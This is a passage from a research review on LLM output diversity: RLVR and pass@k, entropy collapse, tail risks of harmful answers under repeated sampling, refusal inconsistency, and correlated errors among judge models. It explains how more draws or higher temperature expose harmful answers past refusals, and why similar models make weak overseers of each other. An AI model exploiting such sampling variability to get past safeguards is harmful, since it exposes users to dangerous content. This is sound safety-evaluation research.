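Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found that models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards solve more problems in a single attempt, but the models they started from solve more when allowed many attempts. For maths, they compared Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B with versions trained by reinforcement learning. They also tested programming and visual problems, using starting models that had already been fine-tuned.

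The trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them as k grew. In maths, this typically happened when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of maths and physics problems, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. The 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, at least once. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but doesn't teach it new ones.

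They also followed one training run on competition problems, using 2,000 for training and 821 new ones for testing:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement in pass@1 on new problems came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 barely fell. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by about 3 points but lowered pass@256 by more than 4. Meanwhile, pass@1 on the training problems kept rising quickly, which looks like overfitting.

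The same study compared six reinforcement learning algorithms. On MATH500, an easier set of problems, all six trained models had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model (96.4 to 97.4%, against 96.2%). These differences are too small to show that training added anything, but the base model doesn't always score higher at large k.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. The model learned to solve some problems that it couldn't solve in 256 attempts at the start, but it lost the ability to solve a growing number of others. The total number of solvable problems can therefore stay level or fall even as the model learns to solve new ones. When training used only problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks tested.

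### Lucky guesses

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing uniformly at random has a 64% chance of getting the correct answer at least once in 1,024 tries. A high pass@k on such problems could therefore reflect luck as well as reasoning.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both its final answer and its written reasoning (its chain of thought, or CoT) are correct. The formula is the same as for pass@k, except that c counts only these attempts. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning. The base model caught up under ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead under CoT-Pass@K on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024.

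Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding a model only for correct answers can improve its reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time, attempts with sound reasoning get more reward on average, so training makes them more likely. They acknowledge that the argument fails for flawed shortcuts that usually give the right answer.

The trained model's advantage was less apparent on MATH500 and another competition set, and the model showed no improvement on Minerva. An 8-billion-parameter language model judged the reasoning, with several checks per attempt and some manual verification. The new metric partly measures how carefully a model writes out its work, because the judge had to reject incomplete reasoning. A base model that found a real solution but skipped steps could lose credit for it.

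Yue and colleagues had anticipated that lucky guesses could be a problem, so they read the reasoning for the hardest questions, which were solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, the base model had at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. They also found the same crossing in programming, where luck is a poor explanation because a program has to pass a set of tests. Lucky guesses probably inflate the base models' scores on the AIME, but they can't explain the whole pattern.

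### Can reinforcement learning go further?

Another reply is that the training runs were too short. Wen and colleagues report that the researchers behind ProRL, a method for prolonged training, suspected that earlier runs had ended before real exploration could begin. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that the range of problems a model can solve shrinks in a first stage of training and can expand in a second. The run in the table above lost coverage (pass@256) the longer it went on, so more steps alone are not enough. But that run lasted only 450 steps on 2,000 problems, so it is weak evidence about a much longer run on a wider range of problems.

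*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordinary training might stall on problems beyond the model's current ability, because the model never produces a successful attempt to reinforce. The paper therefore argues for adding outside structure through a curriculum. However, a model can fail several times in a row on a problem it is able to solve. If it succeeds on 5% of attempts, it has a 66% chance of failing eight in a row. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that models can also learn solvable sub-tasks and combine them into solutions that the base model lacked.

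The effect of reinforcement learning may also depend on the model it starts from. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a pre-training checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When supervised fine-tuning on the same questions came first, reinforcement learning mainly made existing solutions more likely. However, 32 attempts may be too few to show the earlier model overtaking the trained one. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared a fine-tuned model before and after reinforcement learning. On the 2025 AIME, the gain shrank from 8.3 points at k = 8 to 1.2 at k = 128, but on recent programming problems it was still 5 points at k = 128. The paper attributes the difference to the AIME's small range of possible answers. This is some of the better evidence for the optimists, although it doesn't show what happens beyond 128 attempts.

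The crossing still appears in newer models. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested two Qwen3 models on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@16 | Pass@128 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3% | 20.8% | 31.0% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 19.8% | 29.6% | 39.4% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8% | 27.3% | 38.6% | 58.1% | 68.3% |
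| Qwen3-8B, trained | 28.3% | 42.6% | 50.1% | 60.6% | 66.8% |

Both base models catch up somewhere between 128 and 256 attempts, although their final leads are too small to mean much.

They then combined the two 4B models within each answer. At every step, a program compared the models' most likely next tokens. If these differed, it used the trained model's choice, and otherwise it sampled from the base model. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, but pass@1 was 19.0%, nearly the trained model's level, and pass@256 was 67.5%. At k = 256, the 6-point lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but the similar lead over the base model was not. A mix of whole answers from the two models with the same pass@1 had a pass@256 of only 61.5%.

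So a model can keep the useful changes from reinforcement learning without the full loss of variety. Zhang and colleagues note that this doesn't show whether the training created solutions that the base model could never have found. No finite number of attempts can settle that, since a solution absent from 256 attempts might appear in the next thousand. The dispute is still open as of October 2026, and the models at its centre have at most 32 billion parameters. It is clearer that ordinary training often improves pass@1 much more than pass@k at large k, and that training for too long can lower pass@k at large k.

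### When the attempts stop differing

The entropy of a model's token choices often falls sharply during reinforcement learning. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) describes this entropy collapse as rapid early convergence that makes a model overconfident and less able to explore.

Collapse can also stop the learning itself. GRPO compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

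advantage_i = (reward_i − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If all eight attempts at a problem earn the same reward, none is better than the mean, so there is nothing to reinforce. This happens in less than 1% of groups when a model solves the problem half the time, but in every group when the model always repeats the same attempt, even if that attempt is wrong.

Small choices in the training program can cause entropy to collapse. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) at first used each batch of attempts for two or four updates, and entropy collapsed after about 100 steps. It then switched to one update per batch, so that the model always learned from attempts it had just written.

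But low entropy doesn't fully explain the loss in pass@k. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. They also tried a KL penalty with β = 0.001, which left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128.

### Rewarding the best of k attempts

Training could instead aim at pass@k directly. A simple version samples k attempts at a problem and rewards the whole group if at least one is correct. Unlike the diversity rewards for open-ended writing, this doesn't require a program to judge how different two attempts are. The objective for one problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its gradient is

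k × (1 − p)^(k−1) × (gradient of p)

Ordinary training maximizes p itself, so it has a factor of 1 in place of the first two terms. With k = 16, the product of those two terms is about 14 for a problem that the model solves 1% of the time and about 0.0005 for one that it solves half the time, so training effort shifts to the hard problems. *AceReason-Nemotron* shifted effort in the same direction more crudely, by removing problems that the model solved in more than 6 of 16 attempts, and this improved the results significantly. A problem that the model never solves still gives no signal, however large the factor.

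The objective can lower pass@1. Suppose that one method works on 60% of problems and another on the remaining 40%, and the model can't tell in advance which method a problem needs. The best strategy depends on the number of attempts that training rewards:

| Training objective | Use of the first method | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Pass@2 | 60% | 0.52 | 0.76 | nearly 1 |
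| Pass@16 | 51% | 0.50 | 0.75 | nearly 1 |

The table follows from the formula and assumes that the right method always succeeds. The conflict would be smaller if the model could partly recognize which method to use, and would disappear if it always could.

### Who picks the right attempt?

Pass@k assumes a perfect checker. For a program with a thorough set of tests or a proof that software can verify, something close to one exists. For most questions it doesn't, and a checker's mistakes matter more as correct attempts become rarer. Suppose a checker accepts every correct attempt but also 5% of wrong ones, and the user takes the first attempt it accepts. That attempt is right with probability

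p / (p + 0.05 × (1 − p))

This is 69% if the model solves the problem 10% of the time, but only 17% if it solves it 1% of the time. The extra problems that a base model solves at k = 256 are mostly like the 1% case, so the user would hardly benefit from them without a very good checker. A person can do the checking, but few people will read 256 solutions to find one that works. Olmo 3 also lost some of the variety among its correct attempts in training, but that kind of variety doesn't raise pass@k at all.

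The Qwen3-4B results show how much the checker matters. The table combines accuracy figures from Zhang and colleagues' main run with the average answer lengths they report.

| Procedure | AIME problems solved | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One base attempt | 10.0% | 3,200 |
| 16 base attempts, majority vote | 16.7% | 52,000 |
| 16 base attempts, perfect checker | 30.0% | up to 52,000 |
| One trained attempt | 19.3% | 6,500 |
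| 16 trained attempts, majority vote | 25.8% | 104,000 |
| 16 trained attempts, perfect checker | 40.0% | up to 104,000 |

When the answer is chosen by vote, 16 attempts by the base model solve fewer problems than one attempt by the trained model and use eight times as many tokens. If a perfect checker picks the answer instead, the base model needs only about four attempts to match one trained attempt, but these still use about twice as many tokens. On easier problems, one attempt by a trained model can be almost as good as 16 base attempts with a perfect checker. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, at least one of 16 attempts was correct on 94 to 97% of GSM8K problems for every version of Olmo 3, including the base model, and the finished Think model did nearly as well with a single attempt.

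A developer pays for reinforcement learning once, while users pay for repeated attempts on every question. A more reliable model is usually better for people who can't check the answers. Many varied attempts make sense for a hard problem whose answers can be checked exactly and at little expense, when one success is worth far more than the computation spent on the failures.

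## What does diversity do to safety?

A method that makes a model's unlikely answers more common may produce more harmful and false answers as well as more original jokes. But sameness is also a risk, because when many systems make the same mistake, users can't rely on one system to check another.

### One answer in a thousand

If each answer has probability p of being harmful, the chance that at least one of k independent draws is harmful is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same formula as for pass@k. For p = 0.001 and k = 64, that chance is 6.2%. At the same p, a service that gave out a million answers a day would give out about 1,000 harmful ones.

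Drawing more answers doesn't change p, the chance that any one answer is harmful, but a decoding rule can. Suppose the first token decides whether a model refuses a dangerous request, and at a temperature of 1 it refuses with probability 0.999. At a temperature of 2, the chance of a harmful answer rises from 0.1% to about 3%, and 64 draws would include at least one harmful answer about 86% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of a harmful answer on each draw falls to about one in a million. Raising the temperature moves two options closer to even odds, so it would also make a model that usually complied refuse more often.

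A safety test that samples one answer per prompt will often miss a problem of this size. If each of 313 prompts has a 0.001 chance of producing a harmful answer, the test would find none 73% of the time. Testers who used greedy decoding would never see a harmful answer in this example, however many prompts they tried.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 plainly worded harmful requests. Each model gave one greedy answer per request, then 10,000 more sampled at temperature 1. A judge model classified each answer as harmful or not. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful answer.

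| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A greedy test makes the last four models look about equally safe, but their rare answers differ a great deal.

The judge's mistakes matter more with so many draws. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one false alarm. Olmo 3's low figure suggests a smaller error rate. If all of Olmo 3's flagged answers were false alarms, the error rate would be about two in 100,000, which would explain only 18 of Llama 3.1 8B's 74 points. However, the judge may make more mistakes on some models' answers than on others'.

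### Forecasting from a small test

Developers can't draw 10,000 answers to every prompt that users might send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore estimate the risk at deployment from a much smaller test. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If users send n prompts and get one answer to each, at least one answer shows the behaviour with probability

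1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_n)

For 100,000 prompts at one in 100,000 each, this is 63%, although no single prompt looks dangerous.

Often a few prompts carry much of the risk, so the forecast concentrates on the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the highest scores rise in a straight line with ln n. In terms of the probabilities, this means

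−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−s)

They fit the constants C and s to the ten highest probabilities in the test, then extend the line to larger n.

Suppose one prompt in 100 reaches a probability Q of 0.0001 and one in 1,000 reaches 0.001. Then −ln Q falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by a quarter again with each further factor of ten, Q is 0.6% for the one-in-10,000 prompt, 2% for one in 100,000 and 5% for one in a million.

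Jones and colleagues tried this on two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions, using requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

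Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, because a program can compute it directly from the token probabilities. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would exceed a probability of 0.5 in 75% of cases. They also depend on users sending the same kinds of prompts as the testers, and the experiments covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, while large services handle billions of requests.

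Measuring one prompt's elicitation probability can also take many draws. Angell and colleagues reduce the number by drawing from a modified model that gives harmful answers more often. They weight each harmful answer y by p(y)/q(y), its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. Suppose the modified model gives a harmful answer 5% of the time and the original 0.01%. Then 500 draws from the modified model contain about 25 harmful answers with an average weight of 0.002, and the estimate is 25 × 0.002/500 = 0.0001, or 0.01%. The original model would need 10,000 draws to produce one harmful answer on average.

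In tests, this method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer draws. But innocent rewording could change a request's probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording is a poor guide to what users who word the request differently will see.

### Do models refuse consistently?

Beyond rare failures, models also respond to some requests inconsistently from one sample to the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four open models, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of requests got more than one label across their 20 answers. The table shows the share of requests whose five answers at a given temperature did not all get the same label.

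| Temperature | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% | 12.0% | 5.1% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 15.4% | 17.6% | 12.7% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 20.1% | 18.6% | 17.2% | 11.3% |
| 1 | 22.8% | 18.4% | 23.6% | 12.6% |

At temperature 0, the five answers should be identical, but many weren't, probably because of small rounding differences in the hardware. The judge also added some noise. Qwen2.5 gave five identical answers to 154 requests, and on 9 of those requests the judge labeled the identical answers differently.

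Many of the changes were also fairly mild. When Larsen counted partial help as a refusal, the average share of requests whose labels changed across the 20 answers fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Copyright requests were by far the least stable, and 89% of them had fewer than 16 matching labels out of 20, compared with none of the 15 self-harm requests. Models' answers seem to vary most when it is unclear whether a request is harmful.

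Higher temperatures made refusals less consistent but didn't make models more compliant overall. Compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that less coherent answers may have failed to address the request. Higher temperatures also move the odds of refusal closer to even, which could contribute by adding refusals on requests that a model usually accepts. All four models tested have 7 to 12 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

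Larsen recommends between one and ten answers per request, depending on the temperature. That is a reasonable way to find a model's usual response, but ten draws have only a 1% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in a thousand answers. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) used 100 draws per prompt at each temperature and found harmful answers at every temperature. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also reports failures under repeated sampling, although several models had shown none on most prompts with three answers each. People trying to get around a model's safeguards can exploit the same variability.

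### Safety tests of verbalized sampling

Verbalized sampling draws more unusual answers from a model, so it might also weaken refusals. *Verbalized Sampling* tested this on 353 harmful prompts with six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B. It also tested accuracy on 300 short factual questions from SimpleQA, taking five answers to each.

| Method | Refused harmful prompts | Top answer correct | Any of five correct |
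|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 98.22% | 31.0% | 43.0% |
| Plain list | 97.20% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| Verbalized sampling | 97.45% | 32.9% | 44.8% |
| Verbalized sampling with reasoning | 97.81% | 34.8% | 48.5% |

The share of prompts that models failed to refuse rose from 1.78% to 2.55% with standard verbalized sampling, a relative increase of 43%, but the paper describes the differences in refusal rate as not statistically significant, so the rise may be due to chance. The result is good evidence against a large loss of safety on plainly harmful requests, but weak evidence about rare harmful answers, because a test of this size could easily miss a rise from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. Models also nearly always refuse the prompts used here. Borderline requests, on which Larsen found much more variation, would be a harder test.

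Even under direct prompting, accuracy on the factual questions varied between draws. On 12% of them, the first answer was wrong but at least one of the next four was right.

For lists, the "top answer" is the one with the highest stated probability, or the first one, and the other four don't affect the score. If all five are different, at most one can be correct, so someone shown one at random would see a correct answer at most 9% of the time (44.8% divided by five). Verbalized sampling therefore seems safe for factual questions if the user takes the top answer, but a provider shouldn't show people a random item from the list.

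The averages also combine opposite results from different models. With standard verbalized sampling, the chance that at least one of five answers was correct fell from 60.3% to 49.8% for Qwen3 235B and rose from 25.6% to 38.3% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

### When models make the same mistake

Many developers use one model to check another, which works best if the two fail on different questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined published answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a set with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

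Random choice is too low a baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose three quarters of the independent test-takers who got a question wrong chose the same tempting option, and the rest split evenly between two others. Any two of them would then agree 59% of the time, so 60% agreement isn't proof that the models share a hidden flaw. But when one model checks another, it hardly matters why they agree, since the error gets through either way.

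Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, and a checker gets those right plus another 10%. The checker accepts any answer that matches its own. Both are wrong on the remaining 20%. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those questions, the checker misses 12 of the model's 30 errors per 100 questions and estimates the model's accuracy at 82%. If they gave the same wrong answer on only a third of them, it would miss about seven errors. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in their data, where judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.

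Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the similarity among accurate models, because two accurate models would often give the same correct answer where the key marks it wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy:

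κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models pick the same option when each draws from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is the chance that two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair would agree. If both models are 80% accurate on questions with four options, expected agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 0.65. If their observed agreement is 0.75, κ is about 0.28.

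Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. Models' answers were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

Nine models also judged free-text answers without an answer key. They gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although on the multiple-choice versions Qwen2.5 7B scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 51%. Choosing a judge from another company therefore isn't enough to make it independent.

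Raising the checker's temperature wouldn't solve this, because the checker would then disagree with more of the model's correct answers as well as its wrong ones. A useful checker has to be right where the model is wrong, which requires different knowledge or a different method of checking.

Shared judgments can also do harm on tasks with no answer key. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms judged applicants independently, about 0.3% would get no interview anywhere. When each firm ranked real résumés with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

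Both studies rely mainly on multiple-choice questions and on models from early 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how similar the mistakes of current frontier models are.

### Narrowing on purpose

Some answers should not vary. Dhingra includes refusals and advice in medicine, law and finance, where one wrong answer can cause serious harm. Someone who asks for the maximum dose of a drug needs the correct figure every time, and a person in crisis should always learn how to reach help, whichever words the model uses. Businesses also want customers to get the same answer to the same question, and some laws require businesses to be able to trace how a system reached an answer.

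Consistency is useful only if the repeated answer is right. A model that always gave the same wrong dose would harm more people than one that gave it once in a thousand draws, although a single test would reveal the problem. Consistent models also aren't always cautious. In Larsen's comparison, Gemma 3 12B had the most stable labels but the lowest refusal rate, at 78.5%, while Qwen3 8B was less stable but refused 92.5% of the time.

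Refusal rates also can't detect harms that appear only across a set of answers. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for love stories about a nurse, and by default it wrote about a woman in a heterosexual relationship. The stories repeat a stereotype when taken together, even though each one is harmless. Rios-Sialer argues that loss of diversity should be a central concern of AI safety, and that the question of how to make models safe without making them more alike "remains understudied".

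### Removing the harmful tail

In principle, developers can remove harmful answers without narrowing the rest. Suppose a model tells the five coffee jokes 99.9% of the time and says something harmful otherwise. If its developers remove the harmful answer and rescale the remaining probabilities, the jokes keep their proportions and the effective number stays at 4.3. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would do the same at its optimum if harmful answers earned far less reward and all safe answers earned the same reward. Real rewards, however, also vary with style and helpfulness.

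A provider could instead leave the model varied and check each answer before showing it. Suppose a checker catches 99% of harmful answers and wrongly rejects 2% of harmless ones, and the provider generates a new answer after each rejection. The rate of harmful answers falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000, and the chance of at least one harmful answer among 64 falls from 6.2% to 0.07%. If the wrong rejections are spread evenly, the harmless answers stay as varied as before. But a checker that rejected unusual answers as harmful would remove much of the variety. The 99% figure may also be optimistic if the checker tends to miss the same harmful answers that the model's training missed.

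There is little direct evidence on how well this works. *Verbalized Sampling* gives an example in which a model was asked how to start a forest fire. All its responses were refusals, but they differed: one was short, one included a legal warning and one appealed to the need to protect nature. Varying refusals is much easier than keeping stories both varied and safe.

The 1B Llama model gave more varied answers than the 8B model on NoveltyBench, and it also gave harmful answers to more of Angell and colleagues' requests. That doesn't show that variety caused the harm, because the 1B model also complied with harmful requests far more often under greedy decoding. A better test would apply a diversity method to one model and draw thousands of answers before and after, measuring both the rate of harmful answers and the diversity of the safe ones. *Verbalized Sampling* compared methods but drew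 too few answers to measure rare failures. Angell and colleagues drew enough, but they didn't test a diversity method.

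## What do similar answers do to the people who use them?

People often use a model's answer as a starting point for their own work, so a repetitive model could make its users' work more alike. The loss is hard to notice because each person may still benefit. Suppose ten people each write a metaphor about time for an anthology. Working alone, they have ten different ideas, each worth 6 points out of 10. With an assistant, eight use a river, one a thief and one a weaver, and each metaphor is worth 7. Every writer gains a point, but the anthology has three ideas instead of ten. A writer who gave up the assistant would lose a point, while readers would get the benefit of an extra idea.

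People can't tell whether their work is becoming more like everyone else's by checking it for variety. *Echoes in AI* (2025) cites a study in which each person who used a language model had ideas as diverse as anyone else's, but the users' ideas were less diverse as a group. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024), stories combined more genres when AI did more of the creative work, with an average of 4.07 per story at the highest level of AI involvement and 3.45 without AI. A collection of stories would still be repetitive if every story combined the same four genres.

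### Zero, one or five ideas

Doshi and Hauser (2024) report the best-known experiment on this conflict in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, a second could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people each rated six randomly chosen stories without knowing which writers had received help. In their study, "usefulness" means that a story suits its audience and could become a publishable book.

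| Ideas available | Novelty | Usefulness | Similarity to the group (maximum 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | baseline | baseline | 90.0 |
| One | +5.4% | +3.7% | +0.87 points |
| Up to five | +8.1% | +9.0% | +0.72 points |

The last column compares the embedding of each story with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. Doshi and Hauser describe the increases as 10.7% and 8.9% of the range that the unassisted stories covered. Similarity rose by only about 1%, but the published standard errors imply that this was around half a standard deviation, which is not trivial.

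Readers rated the assisted stories as more novel even though those stories were more alike. Both results can be true because each reader saw only six stories from a mixture of groups, too few to notice a recurring idea.

The benefits went mainly to less creative writers, whom Doshi and Hauser identified with a test that asks for ten unrelated words. When these writers had five ideas available, their novelty ratings rose by 10.7%, while the most creative writers gained almost nothing.

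### The same writers with two models

GPT-4 is an aligned model, so this experiment can't show whether alignment contributed to the effect. Padmakumar and He (2023) compared a base model with an aligned one in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* They hired 38 experienced writers, who wrote 300 essays on ten questions, such as whether it is selfish to pursue risky sports. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with davinci, a base model, and one with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback. When working with a model, the writer could press a key to see five possible continuations, then accept, edit or reject them.

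GPT-3.5 then summarized each essay as a list of key points. The overlap score in the table measures how much two essays' key points use the same words in the same order. An embedding-based measure showed the same pattern.

| | No model | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap with other essays on the topic | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Share of key points that were unique | 79.2% | 77.9% | 73.8% |

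Essays written with the aligned model were significantly more alike than those in either of the other groups. Using the base model made no significant difference to similarity. Writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions from each model, and each model supplied about a third of the final text, so heavier use doesn't explain the result. The comparison comes close to isolating the effect of alignment, although the two models may have differed in other ways.

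The aligned model's suggestions were more repetitive, with an average overlap of 0.20 among the five continuations on the screen, compared with 0.11 for the base model. The text that people typed themselves was no more repetitive than when they worked alone. The essays became more alike because writers pasted in similar text.

### What has held up since

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies, many of them with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. People who used AI produced work that was 0.27 standard deviations more creative than the work of people who didn't, but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse. If scores follow a normal curve, someone with AI would do more creative work than someone without it about 58% of the time. On the same assumption, a work made with AI would be closer to the rest of its group than one made without AI would be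 to its own about 73% of the time.

The figure for diversity comes from only six experiments in four studies, and it shrinks to 0.66 without one outlier. It stayed significant whichever experiment Holzner and colleagues left out. The gain in creativity was less robust, because omitting certain studies made its confidence interval include zero. The researchers also conclude that laypeople benefit from working with AI but domain experts do not, so for experts the collective loss of diversity may come with no individual gain.

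A larger analysis, *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies and found a smaller loss of variety. The conference version, *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* (2026), puts the pooled effect at 0.33 standard deviations. At that size, work made with AI would be more typical than work made without it about 59% of the time. The effect was stronger when people had to solve a specific problem than when they could answer almost anything. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites an extreme case, a reanalysis of ideas for a toy in which only 6% of the ChatGPT ideas were unique, compared with all of the human ones.

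The direction of Doshi and Hauser's result has held, but the average effect is probably small. The later analysis covers studies published up to early 2026, so it doesn't cover writing done with models released since then.

Studies of text written entirely by AI leave out the user's contribution, so they can't replace experiments with assisted writers. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites research in which human essays added two to eight times as much to collective diversity as essays by GPT-4. The experiments with assisted writers found a much smaller difference.

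### When only the best idea counts

A less varied set of ideas isn't always worse for the group. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, point out that a company developing a product cares about its best idea, not its average one. The best idea depends on how many ideas there are, how good they are on average, and how much their quality varies. If quality follows a normal curve, the best of n independent ideas has an expected quality of

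mean + c(n) × standard deviation

where c is about 1.5 for 10 ideas, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. Suppose human ideas have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while AI ideas have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Number of ideas | Best human idea | Best AI idea |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.3 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 8.8 | 8.5 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 9.2 |

The wider spread of human ideas matters more as the set grows. But AI ideas cost almost nothing, so a company might be choosing between 100 human ideas and 1,000 AI ideas, in which case the AI does better. However, the formula overstates how well the AI does because it assumes the ideas are independent, and 1,000 similar ideas amount to far fewer than 1,000 independent ones.

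In the study, people judged ideas for products that would cost students less than $50. GPT-4's ideas were seven times as likely as students' ideas to rank in the top 10%, although they were less diverse. As the number of AI ideas grew from 100 to 1,000, their range widened until it almost matched that of human ideas, but the AI still rarely produced some kinds of ideas that people had proposed.

### Giving people more varied suggestions

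In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, everyone with the same topic received ideas generated from the same prompt. Wan and Kalman (2025) suspected that this caused the loss of diversity. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, they had GPT-4o write 300 plots in the role of ten characters, such as Carlos, a comedy lover from the Caribbean. Plots by different characters had an average similarity of 82.9, compared with 91.0 for plots that GPT-4 wrote from the original prompt.

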